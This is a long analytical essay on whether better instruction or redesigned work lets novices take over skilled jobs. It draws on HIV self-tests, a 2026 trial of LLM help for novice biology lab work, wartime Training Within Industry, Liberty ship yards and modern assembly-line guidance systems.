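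People who use home HIV tests can misread the result. *Exploring the diagnostic accuracy of an HIV self-test* describes a study in which fewer than a quarter of unsupervised participants did the test correctly. Participants read 79 percent of strong positive results correctly, but only 27 percent of faint ones. In another study, researchers replaced the manufacturer's leaflet with an 11-step guide and pictures of the possible results, and untrained users achieved a sensitivity of 97.4 percent. Better instructions may explain some of the difference, though the studies had different participants. A manufacturer could also redesign the test to display a word instead of a line, as digital pregnancy tests do.

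High success rates for home tests can leave out people who had trouble with the test. In *Feasibility and robustness of an oral HIV self-test in a rural community*, untrained South African users identified 101 of 102 positive results, or 99 percent. The calculation excluded participants who found their result invalid or could not say what it was, and 11 of them had HIV. Counting those 11 as failures lowers the rate to 101 of 113, or 89 percent.

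### Have kits deskilled research?

Researchers buy kits too. They can order pretested enzymes and premixed solutions, and pay companies to carry out whole operations. But a research project is much less predictable than a diagnostic test, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

Synthetic biology is an attempt to standardise the biology itself. In *What rough beast?*, Mukunda, Oye and Mohr (2009) describe its aim as modular biological parts that more people could assemble into useful devices more reliably, quickly and cheaply. This resembles manufacturing with interchangeable parts. Mukunda and colleagues also consider what wider access might mean for security and stress how uncertain the answer is. They suggest combining regulation, surveillance, further research and safety features built into the technology.

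The biosecurity scholars Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubt that skill has become so much less important. They argue that those who warn about deskilling focus on materials and published information and neglect the people and institutions that use them. In their view, much of the necessary know-how is tacit and local, held by teams that have worked together for years. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ouagrham-Gormley argued from the history of state weapons programmes that money and trained scientists were not enough when poor organisation kept people from sharing what they knew.

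Both views can be partly right, because a kit can deskill one operation without deskilling the whole project. Someone still has to choose the kit, recognise an implausible result and work out what went wrong. The American factory records of the 1890s fit a similar pattern.

How far suppliers can standardise biological parts is still in dispute. Unlike an interchangeable steel pin, a biological part that works in one setting may behave differently in another, and somebody then has to adjust it. If suppliers can make parts that work in most settings, the need for local know-how should shrink. The evidence on each side is weak. In 2009 the deskilling view was largely a forecast, and most of the historical programmes operated before today's kits existed. Secrecy also gave those programmes problems that an open laboratory doesn't have.

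### A randomised trial of instruction

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together modelled a complex workflow. Everyone could search the internet, and a random half could also use large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using LLMs, but nobody taught them the laboratory work or told them which materials to use.

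The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 participants with LLMs completed it (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The difference was not significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 and 18.8 percent. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

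They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than a planned one would. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling, although the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5 percent. Participants with LLMs also tended to get further through the tasks.

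The trial changed the instruction and kept the work the same. Both groups had the same equipment and supplies, so comparing them can't show how much those had already reduced the skill required. The low success rate in both groups does show that modern supplies had not removed the need for skill, at least for this workflow. About 94 percent of the novices failed to complete the sequence, despite a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks of access to online information.

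The researchers redesigned the work in ways that made it easier. They set up the laboratory, obtained the materials, divided the workflow into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But participants could not ask a colleague for help, as newcomers to an ordinary laboratory can, and this made the work harder.

A trial with four groups could also measure the effect of redesign. Researchers could give each group either an older or a newer version of a routine diagnostic test, with either basic or better instructions, to find out whether good instruction matters less once a kit has simplified the job.

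Tacit knowledge is an obvious explanation for the LLMs' small effect, but incorrect advice may also have contributed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show movements that are hard to describe. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), an analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, found that the LLMs often gave incorrect advice. Some novices may have failed because of that advice, and their failures would tell us little about what correct instruction could achieve. The analysis also found that the advice had become more accurate by 2026, so the trial may underestimate how much newer models can help.

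More accurate advice would not necessarily make laboratory work more successful. Researchers now use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Another study of novices, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), used only written and computer-based tasks. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of novices using 2026 AI models in a laboratory.

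## Training Within Industry and wartime job instruction

The novices in the biology trial had no experienced colleague to ask for help. During the Second World War, the US government ran Training Within Industry, a programme that taught factory supervisors how to teach newcomers a job. According to *Management and Skilled Supervision*, a government bulletin, more than twenty million people were then doing important jobs that were fairly new to them. Admirers of the programme credit it with cutting training from years to months or even weeks. If they are right, it is the best large-scale evidence for instruction.

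The government founded the programme in August 1940, soon after the fall of France, and borrowed its four leaders from large companies such as Standard Oil and Western Electric. Three of them already knew the methods of Charles Allen, a vocational teacher from Massachusetts. Allen had trained instructors for American shipyards during the First World War, when the yards needed ten times as many workers as before. *TWI 監督者訓練プログラム導入の歴史的意義* (Otsuka, 2013), a Japanese history of the programme, reports that more than a thousand instructors took the six-week training courses.

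Allen, the programme's source on teaching, thought that skilled workers who planned lessons often confused what was hard to do with what was hard to learn. He wanted teachers to teach jobs in the order that made them easiest to learn, even if the factory did them in a different order. He believed explanation alone helped only people who already had some experience, and that a pupil's failure in the final test was the teacher's failure. But if an employer needed output quickly, he recommended narrower jobs, with each person trained thoroughly in one kind of work instead of a little in several.

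### Four steps and a lamp cord

Allen divided a lesson into preparation, presentation, application and testing. Huntzinger's *The Roots of Lean* shows that the wartime course, Job Instruction, renamed these steps prepare, present, try out and follow up. Trainers demonstrated the method by giving someone a bad lesson in wiring an electric cord and then a good one. The task included tying a knot in the cord so that a tug would pull on the knot instead of the electrical connections.

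Before the lesson, the supervisor breaks the job into steps and writes down the key points, the few details that decide whether a step succeeds. For the knot, these include how much loose wire to leave and which side of the cord each loop must pass. The supervisor then prepares the learner by asking what he already knows and explaining what the knot is for. To present the job, the supervisor ties the knot slowly, one step at a time, and explains each key point. In the try-out, the learner ties it while the supervisor corrects mistakes, then ties it again and explains the key points himself. Finally, the learner works alone, knowing whom to ask for help, and the supervisor checks on him less and less often.

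The cord and the knot stay the same throughout, so this is instruction rather than redesign. The try-out helps with the gap Polanyi described between what a teacher can say and what a pupil must discover, because the pupil makes the attempt in front of someone who can see what went wrong. But it also means the method takes a lot of experienced people's time. According to AllAboutLean's *JI*, the method works best with one learner at a time and is poorly suited to classroom teaching.

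The programme first tried to spread the method through the Office of Production Management's *How to Train Production Operators* (1940), a bulletin published that November for workers about to "break in" a newcomer. According to *How to Quickly Multiply Skilled Workers*, a consultant's account of the programme, its leaders expected factories to do the rest but soon learned that printed principles and steps were not enough, and that supervisors also had to practise teaching. From 1941, trainers therefore taught groups of about ten supervisors in five two-hour sessions, and each supervisor brought a job from his own workplace to practise teaching. By September 1945 the programme had issued 1,005,170 certificates in Job Instruction.

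### The lens grinders

The programme's first assignment, in the summer of 1940, was to find 350 more lens grinders for arms production. Mastering the trade took about five years. Michael Kane, one of the programme's leaders, studied the work with his team and found that it consisted of about twenty operations, only a few of which needed precision. They proposed teaching newcomers the fourteen easier operations and leaving the others to the existing grinders. This applied Babbage's principle by redesigning the job before training anyone to do it. The Office of Production Management's *Training within industry. Precision lens grinding* (1941) was the first in a series of bulletins that offered other employers an example.

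Accounts differ on how much time this saved. AllAboutLean, drawing on the programme's final report, reports a fall from sixty months to less than four. Other accounts give four to six months by the end of 1940 and less than six weeks by 1945. The 1945 figure does not necessarily contradict the earlier ones, since teaching could have improved further by then.

None of these figures fairly measures how much teaching improved, because sixty months was the time needed to learn the whole trade. If all twenty operations had taken equally long to learn, each would have taken three months, so a newcomer who spent nearly four months learning one operation would have learned no faster than before. A newcomer who learned all fourteen easy operations in four months would have learned much faster, since they would previously have taken 42 months. But the easy operations had probably never taken three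 months each. To separate the effect of better teaching from the effect of learning fewer operations, we would need to know how many operations each newcomer learned and how long the same operations took to learn under the old system.

The teaching was careful. Otsuka describes Kane's fourteen-step plan for making a prism for a military sight. Trainees learned to remove and clean the glass second, although it was the fourth step in production. Fitting the prism to a gauge by hand and making the final corrections came last. In one grinding step, the worker picked up a block, placed it on a ring, and pressed while drawing it across. The key points included counting the strokes, watching their length and pressing moderately. A newcomer can count strokes after being told once, but has to try pressing to learn what moderate pressure feels like.

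Kane also recognised that his method would take longer for an unfamiliar product. If a factory was expanding its usual work, a few interested supervisors could start training with a good model to copy. For a new product, engineers first had to divide the work into operations and design a method for each. A small group of experienced workers then tried the methods, improved them and discovered the key points. Supervisors could teach newcomers only after these steps were complete.

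#### Dilution and upgrading

Dilution meant giving less skilled people part of a skilled worker's job. British engineering unions accepted it for the duration of the First World War, on condition that the old practices return afterwards. In the United States, the Council of National Defense handed its work on training for war industries to a Training and Dilution Service in the Department of Labor.

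Training Within Industry preferred the term "upgrading," which meant that experienced workers would move to harder jobs, less experienced ones would take their places, and newcomers would start at the bottom. The *Saturday Evening Post* reported in May 1941 that master machinists were moving up while young people with six to twelve weeks of training on a single machine filled the vacancies. Shipyards trained welders on the same principle. The programme advised employers to match promotions with higher pay, and a 1941 agreement covering San Francisco's shipyards combined training with wage increases.

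Dilution and upgrading can happen in the same factory. A novice takes over the easy part of a skilled job, and the skilled worker spends more time on the hard part. The skilled worker may gain, but the novice still learns only a fraction of the trade.

### The engine plant at Lockland

Early in 1940, the Wright company agreed to deliver 1,000 aircraft engines a month, on top of its existing orders, and decided to build a new factory at Lockland, Ohio. According to the Office of Production Management's 1941 bulletin *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant*, the factory would need 10,000 employees by January 1942. Wright could not find enough skilled craftsmen, so it divided their jobs into single operations and planned to train people for each one.

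| Job | Planned training |
|---|---|
| Machine operator | 4-week course, then 6 to 8 weeks beside an experienced operator |
| Maker of sand cores for cylinder-head castings | 8 weeks for the first group; later groups to reach about half of full efficiency after 4 weeks |
| Engine tester or assembler | 10-week course at a local high school, then further training |
| Toolmaker and similar crafts | Apprenticeship, or transfer from Wright's main factory |

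Future machine operators spent the first week of their four-week course on drawings, arithmetic and measuring instruments, and the other three learning one machine, practising on rejected engine parts. The training took 10 to 12 weeks altogether.

The Office of Production Management claimed that most operations at Wright were accurate to two ten-thousandths of an inch (0.005 mm). Reaching that accuracy after three months would be impressive for a novice, but two sample instruction sheets in the bulletin show easier work. On one, the trainee cuts a metal hub to between 2.835 and 2.839 inches, a 0.004-inch range that is at least ten times as wide as the quoted accuracy would allow.

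The other sheet, for drilling and reaming a hole, has 24 steps. Eleven of them deal with a fixture, its clamps, its bushings or a go/no-go gauge. The instructor must explain why the learner should clean chips off the fixture, how tight the clamps should be and what the bushing does. The novice mostly learned how to use a jig properly, so the lesson would make little sense without the tooling.

Wright's recruits were more qualified than typical novices. The company tested applicants for intelligence, temperament and mechanical ability, and required machine trainees to have finished high school or vocational school. Many of those at the company's own school had spent two or more years in college, and many had worked in machine shops, though usually about ten years earlier. Wright also brought some 350 supervisors and other key workers from its existing factories. With another 250 recruited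 locally, it planned to have roughly one supervisor for every 15 operators.

These were plans and forecasts from the plant's first months. By January 1943, Army inspectors at Lockland were complaining about improper inspection and faulty engines to the Truman Committee, which investigated war production for the Senate. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation* reports that a preliminary investigation found a considerable basis for the complaints.

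The committee reported that inspectors who refused engines that leaked gasoline risked being transferred. A U.S. Senate history quotes an Army Air Forces inspector who complained about rough bearings from Wright and was told that "during war time we couldn't be too choosey". The Air Forces sent General William Knudsen, a former General Motors executive, to investigate. He confirmed that inspection had been careless but found no proof that many defective engines had left the plant, as some employees believed. Time's *Truman v. a Giant* reported in July 1943 that the committee called his conclusion "wishful thinking". Wright's parent company denied ever knowingly selling defective products.

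The investigation makes Lockland's output a poor measure of its training. A factory staffed with novices relies on gauges and inspectors to catch errors, and if inspectors accept bad parts, nobody can tell from the number of engines how well the novices worked. The investigation does not establish that poorly trained operators made the faulty parts, since a skilled machinist can also make bad parts if the tools are worn, the material is poor or the manager wants more engines.

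After the inquiry, production at Lockland fell by 85 percent from its peak in March 1943, to one-thirteenth of the planned capacity, according to Time. The peak came two months after the inspectors' complaints, so it may have included engines that stricter inspectors would have rejected. Production may have fallen because inspectors began rejecting bad work, or because they became too frightened to approve good work, as industry rumours suggested.

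### What the training did for firms

By the programme's own figures, 48 percent of the plants that reported results in May 1943 had cut training time by at least a quarter, and by September 1945 all reporting plants had. But Otsuka notes that the programme began collecting such figures only after managers and Congress asked for evidence. Of more than 16,000 participating plants and unions, only a little over 600 plants had sent in results, and factories with good results had more reason to report them.

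A cable maker in Long Island City is a better example of what Job Instruction might do, because Otsuka mentions no other course there. The company had 800 employees and was producing only half of what the Army required. After 67 supervisors took the course, the share of material scrapped fell from 15 percent at the start of January to 2 percent for the whole month. By April, daily output had risen from 4.6 to 10 million feet.

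Some of the later increase may have come from keeping workers longer, since staff turnover fell from 25 percent in February to 7 percent in April. The early fall in scrap is harder to explain that way, because turnover had hardly changed by then. We would expect such a fall if workers had been making simple mistakes that a supervisor could correct. But a visitor who spends days finding out why a factory is failing may also prompt other improvements, and the programme had good reason to publicise its most dramatic success.

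In *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021) made a much more careful comparison, following all 11,575 firms that applied to the programme, most of them large manufacturers. Because of the war, these firms lost an average of 23 percent of their workers to military service, and more than half had to start making a different kind of product.

The government wanted to give every firm that applied all three main courses: Job Instruction; Job Methods, which taught supervisors to improve how people did a job; and Job Relations, which taught them to manage people. It had too few trainers, so 48 percent of the applicants got no training and only 7 percent got all three courses. Each trainer could teach one course and worked in one of 364 small districts, visiting firms in the order they had applied. Whether a firm received a particular course therefore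 depended largely on which trainers its district happened to have.

This makes the untrained applicants a good comparison group. They had asked for the same help, and before the programme their sales and productivity had followed the same trends as those of the trained firms. Bianchi and Giorcelli also found that a firm's size, sales and other characteristics did not predict whether it would get training.

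| Effect of training, compared with untrained applicants | Within one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +5.3% | +16% |
| Productivity | +6% | +27% |

The effect on sales peaked at 21.7 percent in the eighth year. These effects are large for courses that took each supervisor ten hours, and they are the best evidence that the programme as a whole worked. They are much weaker evidence about teaching novices, because only 24 percent of the trained firms took a single course and the figures mostly reflect combinations of two or three.

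Even an exact estimate of Job Instruction's effect would combine the effects of instruction and redesign. Bianchi and Giorcelli found that firms improved only the management practices that their own courses covered. For firms that took Job Instruction, these included setting standard procedures, improving the lighting, keeping the floor tidy, maintaining machines regularly and recording why they broke down. A worker with no new instruction could do better at a well-lit, newly repaired machine.

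The productivity gain grew for a decade, even though many of the trained managers left after the war, which also suggests that faster training was not the only cause. If supervisors had only helped wartime recruits learn their jobs sooner, the gain should have shrunk as recruits at other firms gained experience. Supervisors may have kept teaching new employees better, but lasting changes in procedures and maintenance would produce the same pattern.

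Wartime records could provide better and more direct evidence of faster learning than a rise in sales. Firms that lost workers to the draft had to propose a replacement for each and estimate how long the new worker would take to become fully productive. If Job Instruction helped workers learn faster, those estimates should have fallen more at firms that had received it than at firms still waiting for it. The estimates might be biased, however, because firms could use the same forms to request draft exemptions for some workers, which gave them a reason to exaggerate how hard those workers were to replace.

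## Redesign and learning in the Liberty ship yards

American shipyards needed newcomers as badly as the engine plants did. Some of their supervisors took Job Instruction, but the yards relied more on changing how they built ships. In 1941 the US Maritime Commission, which managed merchant shipbuilding, began ordering large numbers of a simple cargo vessel called the Liberty ship. Over four years, 16 yards delivered 2,580 of the standard model. Employment in American shipyards rose from under 200,000 in mid-1940 to roughly 1.7 million at the end of 1943, so most workers must have been new to the industry.

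At the largest yards, the labour needed for each ship fell by half or more, and economists have long disagreed about why. If the cause was better equipment, a new yard could have installed it and had much of the gain from its first ship, whereas if the cause was people gaining experience, the yard would have had to build many ships first.

### Welding on the flat

A Liberty ship had almost 600,000 feet (about 180 km) of welded joints, and welders did about a third of the direct labour. A weld's difficulty depends partly on its position. If two plates lie flat, gravity keeps the molten metal in the joint. On a vertical seam the metal sags, and on an overhead seam it can drip, so the welder has to control the tool much more closely.

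Shipbuilders had traditionally built hulls piece by piece on the slipway, the berth from which they launched the ship. Welders had to work on each seam at whatever angle it lay. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, describes how the new yards moved much of this work off the slipway. Steel entered at one side of the yard and passed through a large prefabrication area, where workers made major sections of the ship. There they could position the plates to make hand welding easier or to let a machine do the welding. Cranes then lifted the finished sections onto the hull.

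Positioning the work served the same purpose as a fixture in a machine shop. Welders still had to make sound joints, but newcomers could start on flat seams without first learning the harder ones. The yards could not avoid difficult seams altogether, because welders had to join the sections together on the slipway.

Prefabrication also let a yard build more ships by shortening the time each hull spent on a slipway, since the number of slipways limited output. Workers usually laid the next keel within a day of a launch.

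The California Shipbuilding Corporation in Los Angeles, known as Calship, spent 1.735 million labour hours and 273 days on its first ship. Its last Liberty ship, delivered in May 1944, took 475,000 hours and 48 days. Thompson gives similar figures for the other large yards:

| Yard | Hours, first ship | Hours, last ship | Fewest hours | Days, first ship | Days, last ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
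| Calship | 1,735,000 | 475,000 | 406,000 | 273 | 48 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 | 302,000 | 159 | 27 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 1,199,000 | 465,000 | 412,000 | 244 | 40 |
| Oregon | 1,058,000 | 530,000 | 294,000 | 253 | 25 |

Calship's labour hours fell by 73 percent, but the price of a ship fell by only 29 percent, from $3.8 million to $2.7 million, presumably because steel and machinery made up much of the cost. All four yards set their records for fewest labour hours before their last ship. Calship set its record in June 1943, almost a year before it finished its last Liberty ship.

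### Experience or equipment

A learning curve relates the labour in each unit to the number of units a factory has already made. Allen Searle, who studied the yards in 1945, found that labour hours per ship fell by 12 to 24 percent each time a yard's total output doubled. Calship fits this range. Its total output doubled about 8.4 times between its first ship and its 336th, and a fall of 14 percent at each doubling would reduce 1.735 million hours per ship to about 490,000, close to the actual figure.

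The economist Leonard Rapping tried to separate experience from other causes in *Learning and World War II Production Functions* (1965). He pooled data from 15 yards and estimated an equation of this form:

monthly output = A × e^(λt) × slipways^α × labour hours^β × past output^γ

The first two terms allow for a general starting level and for steady progress over time (t). The number of slipways stands in for the yard's capital (its buildings and equipment). The exponent γ measures the effect of experience. It averaged 0.23 in Rapping's estimates, so a yard that had doubled its past output got about 17 percent more from the same slipways and labour (2^0.23 = 1.17). Thompson gives the range across Rapping's estimates as 11 to 34 percent, but these appear to be the exponents themselves (0.11 to 0.34), which correspond to gains of about 8 to 27 percent per doubling. Once Rapping had allowed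 for past output, the passage of time made no significant difference, which suggested that yards improved by building ships.

Rapping urged "extreme caution" in reading these results, but later writers were less careful. The economist Robert Lucas called the Liberty ships the best evidence he knew on this kind of productivity growth. He thought the yards had provided an unusually clean experiment because they had made one product for years, apparently with much the same equipment.

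Thompson went to the National Archives and found that the equipment had changed a great deal. At Calship, the first 14 slipways and their supporting facilities accounted for only a third of the spending the Maritime Commission eventually authorised. In January 1942, after workers had laid 19 keels, the Commission approved $2.8 million for more prefabrication buildings and for electrical and automatic welding. In June, after 50 keels, it approved $1.9 million for cranes that could lift larger sections and for more welding equipment. Rapping's measure left out nearly all of this investment because the number of slipways hardly changed.

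This makes the learning curve hard to interpret. A yard's equipment and its past output grew together, and at Calship the correlation between their logarithms was 0.91. When Thompson fitted Rapping's equation to Calship, the exponent on past output was 0.30, and when he replaced past output with the money authorised for capital, it was 0.34. If an equation contains only one of the two, its exponent could include the effect of both.

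Managers may have known what equipment to buy only because they had already been building ships. Thompson replied that new orders had prompted the investment. Calship won a contract for 109 more ships on 16 January 1942, the day the Commission approved the new prefabrication buildings, and one for 60 more on 16 June, the day it approved the cranes. The orders explain the timing of the investment, but not how managers knew what to buy. Thompson himself cites the historian Frederic Lane's account of Admiral Howard Vickery, the Commission's vice-chairman, who travelled from yard to yard telling each what the others did better. Experience at one yard could therefore guide the choice of equipment at another.

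Differences between yards partly support Thompson. Four yards with above-average productivity had an average of 41 tons of crane capacity per slipway, compared with 27 tons at three less productive yards. The four also had about 60 percent more prefabrication space. But one of them, Calship, had no more space per slipway than the average of the three less productive yards.

### The first twenty ships

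Thompson then estimated how much each cause had contributed at Calship, and his estimates depend heavily on what he assumed about the first twenty ships. Construction of the yard began in January 1941, and workers laid the first keel that May among unfinished buildings. Vickery told Congress that it took about a year "to put a yard in and get really producing". Thompson therefore attributed the entire 45 percent fall in labour hours over the first twenty ships to the completion of the yard.

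He had good reasons to think the unfinished yard mattered. Labour hours varied erratically from ship to ship until late January 1942, then fell fairly steadily. The twentieth ship took 157 days, and the next, begun two weeks later, took 119. This was the largest drop between any two successive ships. At a yard in South Portland, Maine, only three of seven planned cranes were working in January 1942, and workers were welding two of the four ships under construction largely by hand.

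But people usually learn fastest at the start. The first twenty ships cover 4.3 of Calship's 8.4 doublings, so the 14 percent learning curve predicts a fall of about 48 percent over those ships. Learning alone could account for the entire gain that Thompson attributed to construction. Both causes probably contributed, and the records he found don't show how much of the yard was usable when workers built each ship.

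For the other 286 standard ships, Thompson compared labour hours with the yard's equipment and workforce. He knew when the Commission approved spending but not when the equipment was ready, so he assumed, among other things, that each project began ten days after approval and that the yard could install $1 million of equipment a month. He estimated that 1 percent more capital reduced labour per ship by 1.6 percent, while 1 percent more employment raised it by 0.6 percent. By the end of the programme, in his calculation, investment had reduced labour requirements by 70 percent and growth in the workforce had raised them by 30 percent. On average, only about 5 percent of the fall in labour per ship remained unexplained, which left almost nothing to attribute to learning.

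The estimate for capital is suspiciously large, since it implies that doubling the cranes, buildings and welding machines would cut the labour in a ship by two-thirds. Thompson's method may explain this. To correct for errors in his capital figures, he used only the changes in capital that he could predict from the date and the number of ships already begun. But that number is also the usual measure of experience, so if experience made the yard faster, his method would have attributed the gain to capital.

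In the version he published in 2001, Thompson attributed much of the gain to capital, but no longer nearly all of it, and he allowed that learning may have contributed. That seems a more reasonable reading of the evidence. Experience improved the yards much less than Rapping's equation suggests, but Calship's records do not show that it was unimportant.

### Cracked hulls

In January 1943 a new tanker, the *Schenectady*, split in two while moored in calm water at Portland, Oregon. Similar fractures had already occurred in several Liberty ships, and many more followed. Of the 306 standard Liberty ships built at Calship, 63 eventually fractured, and in 19 of these the damage sank or endangered the ship. About 13 or 15 percent of all Liberty ships fractured, depending on the version of Thompson's study.

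Ships that took less labour to build were more likely to crack. Thompson estimated the risk over two and a half years of service, allowing for when each ship was built. Among ships begun before May 1943, the predicted chance of a fracture rose from about zero to almost a third as direct labour fell from 1.25 million to 350,000 hours per ship.

Careless work is an obvious explanation. Investigators found poor supervision and welding at several yards, and at Calship some welders had passed their qualifying tests with sample plates others had made. In Baltimore, prosecutors charged nine welders with "slugging", filling a joint with loose electrodes or pieces of iron and welding over the top. This was much faster than welding the whole joint, and some yards paid bonuses for speed. The American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, had told inspectors and yards in early 1942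 that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more than full durability.

Some of these defects had little to do with skill, since a welder who slugs a joint may know how to weld it properly. But prefabrication had made welding easier for newcomers without making their errors easier to see. A gauge shows at once that a hole is too small, whereas a joint with a neat surface can be mostly empty inside.

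Another explanation for the cracks is brittle steel and hull design. The steel of the time could lose its toughness in cold water, and the square corners of the hatches concentrated stress. A crack often stops at the edge of a riveted plate, but it can continue into the next plate if the two are welded. When the ore ship *Belle Isle* cracked across its deck in February 1943, rivets along its sides kept it from breaking in two.

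Engineers changed the design in the spring of 1943. Thompson estimated that the changes cut the risk of a fracture from a third to about a tenth for a ship that took 350,000 hours of direct labour. If poor workmanship had been the only cause of fractures, a new design should not have helped so much. However, his estimate compares ships begun before and after the start of May 1943. Inspectors had started visiting the yards to look for bad welding shortly before then, so better supervision may account for some of the improvement.

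Ships of the same design cracked more often when they took less labour to build, which design and steel can't easily explain. The simplest account is that bad welds gave cracks somewhere to start, and the steel and design let them spread. But the ships built faster also had more automatic welding, which weakened some important joints, so the link with labour hours doesn't show how much newcomers were to blame.

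Thompson also estimated the losses from fractures. He assumed that a serious fracture required 150,000 hours of repairs and took the ship out of service for two months, and that a lesser one required 50,000 hours and one month. On those figures, the expected loss was never more than 3 percent of the labour used to build the first ship. Most of the saving would remain even if the loss were much higher, but Thompson's estimate does not include the danger to the crew.

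### What the second shift inherited

Wartime records can't show whether the know-how that yards did gain was held by their workers. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) examined this question in a modern car factory, using records of nearly 200,000 cars. The company had just redesigned the car and reorganised the assembly line, so everyone was starting on something new. The equipment then stayed essentially the same all year, which avoids the main problem with the Liberty ship evidence.

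When regular production began in August, the average car had about 70 defects, including those that workers corrected before it left the factory. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the year about 10. Independent checks of finished cars showed a similar rate of improvement, so workers had not simply stopped reporting problems.

The factory added a second shift seven weeks after the first. The second-shift workers had spent only one week watching the people who already did their jobs. They had fewer defects per car than the first shift from the start, and their rate averaged 5 to 10 percent lower over the year. If the improvement had depended on each worker's practice, the second shift should have started closer to 70 defects per car.

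Levitt and colleagues concluded that most of what the factory had learned was in its equipment and organisation. One way it got there, they write, was through whiteboards where each team listed its problems. About every two weeks, managers came round and fixed those they could at a reasonable cost. An adjusted tool then worked better for whoever used it next. The same stations also tended to cause trouble on both shifts, which suggests that the problem was the work at the station rather than the person doing it.

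Defects rose only slightly when workers were absent, which also suggests that know-how did not belong to particular people. This is weaker evidence than the second shift's results, because team members rotated through one another's tasks and could probably cover for someone who was away.

The know-how transferred much less well to new versions of the car, even though the workers were experienced and the production line had been improved. The second version started with many more defects than the first had at that point, and took four weeks to catch up. The third still had about 16 defects per car in the last twelve weeks of the year, compared with about 8 for the others.

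These findings make learning and redesign look less like competing explanations. The first shift discovered the problems, managers changed the work, and the newcomers on the second shift then did well after a week of watching. We don't know how much assembly work they had done elsewhere, so they may not have been novices. Still, they didn't have to repeat the first shift's seven weeks of mistakes. A similar process at Calship would explain why the effects of experience and equipment are so hard to separate there.

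### Aircraft plants under pressure

Learning curves can also mislead because governments prefer to buy from productive factories. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) found this in American wartime aircraft production. Production lines with more accumulated output were already more productive a year earlier, so some of the productivity attributed to their experience existed before they gained it.

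To get around this, Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy. When the Air Forces wanted more bombers, orders rose even at bomber plants that had not become more productive. He therefore predicted demand for each production line from the output of all the other lines making the same broad type of aircraft. A 1 percent rise in demand increased the number of aircraft built per hour of labour by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was similar after he allowed for factory space, investment in machinery and the number of shifts each plant ran, so it did not come only from more equipment or longer hours.

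The improvement in output per labour hour was about 60 percent larger at plants that were already using their equipment most heavily than at other plants. Ilzetzki suggests that managers without spare capacity have to find better methods because they cannot meet new orders by running another shift. Plants were not randomly assigned to the two groups, but he found much the same difference after adjusting for their age.

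The better methods were often redesigns of the kind Ford had used decades earlier. Before the war, aircraft makers built planes almost by hand, to each customer's specification. During the war they standardised their models, made parts interchangeable and arranged the work along a line. Ilzetzki's team searched newspapers and company reports for these changes and found them at nearly half the plants. Among the heavily used plants, those that had built more aircraft were more likely to adopt the new methods a year later, but experience made no difference at the other plants. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that experience did little to bring in new methods unless managers had a reason to act on it.

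Interchangeable parts also let aircraft companies send work to small feeder plants, often in towns that still had people to hire. For the median aircraft plant, the share of labour hours worked in feeder plants rose from 10 to 30 percent. According to an official history of the Air Forces, this opened the work to unskilled people but made scheduling harder and increased the burden on managers. After the war, many executives said subcontracting had been more trouble than it was worth.

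## Software that directs workers' hands

The managers who sent aircraft work to feeder plants had to keep track of what each plant should make next. Software can now plan a single worker's tasks in this way, down to which bin to reach into. Before the worker can follow the instructions, engineers must number the bins, enter the parts list and install lamps, cameras or projectors. The projected weld marks at Holden and the dentist's navigation screen needed similar preparation.

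Such systems therefore fall between instruction and redesign. A knowledgeable adviser with a camera could provide much of the benefit in any workshop if most of it comes from the instructions, but if most of it comes from the preparation, somebody has to prepare each workplace first.

### Lit bins and locked tools

A pick-to-light system has a lamp on every parts bin. When a product reaches the worker, software looks up its parts list and switches on the lamp at the first bin. The worker takes the part, and the next lamp comes on when the worker presses a button or a sensor detects their hand. The worker doesn't have to know the part's name or tell apart two screws that differ by a millimetre. The lighted bins that Grout described are an example.

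Somebody has to install the lamps, enter a parts list for each version of the product and keep an accurate record of which bin holds which part. If a stocker fills the short-screw bin with long screws, the lamp will direct every worker to the wrong screw, and a novice is less likely than an experienced worker to notice.

A projector and a camera can replace the lamps and buttons. *Augmented Reality at the Workplace* (Funk, 2016), a doctoral thesis from the University of Stuttgart, describes a workbench where a projector lit up the correct bin and a camera detected the worker's hand. This avoids wiring each bin, but when workers reached across with the right arm to a bin on the left, the system often registered a pick from the wrong bin.

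A worker tightening screws has to decide which screw comes next and how tight it should be. A powered screwdriver with an electronic controller can take over both decisions. It stops at a set torque, or twisting force, and stays switched off until the worker has completed the previous step, such as scanning a part. If the job needs six screws and the controller has counted five, the clamp holding the product can stay shut. The system is a version of Shingo's motion-step device that uses software to enforce the order of steps.

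An engineer first has to find the right torque for each joint and program the sequence. Torque alone is an imperfect check, because a screw that starts crooked can jam and reach the set torque before it has pulled the parts together. A controller that also measures how far the screw turned can detect many of these cases, but then somebody has to work out an acceptable range of turns for every joint.

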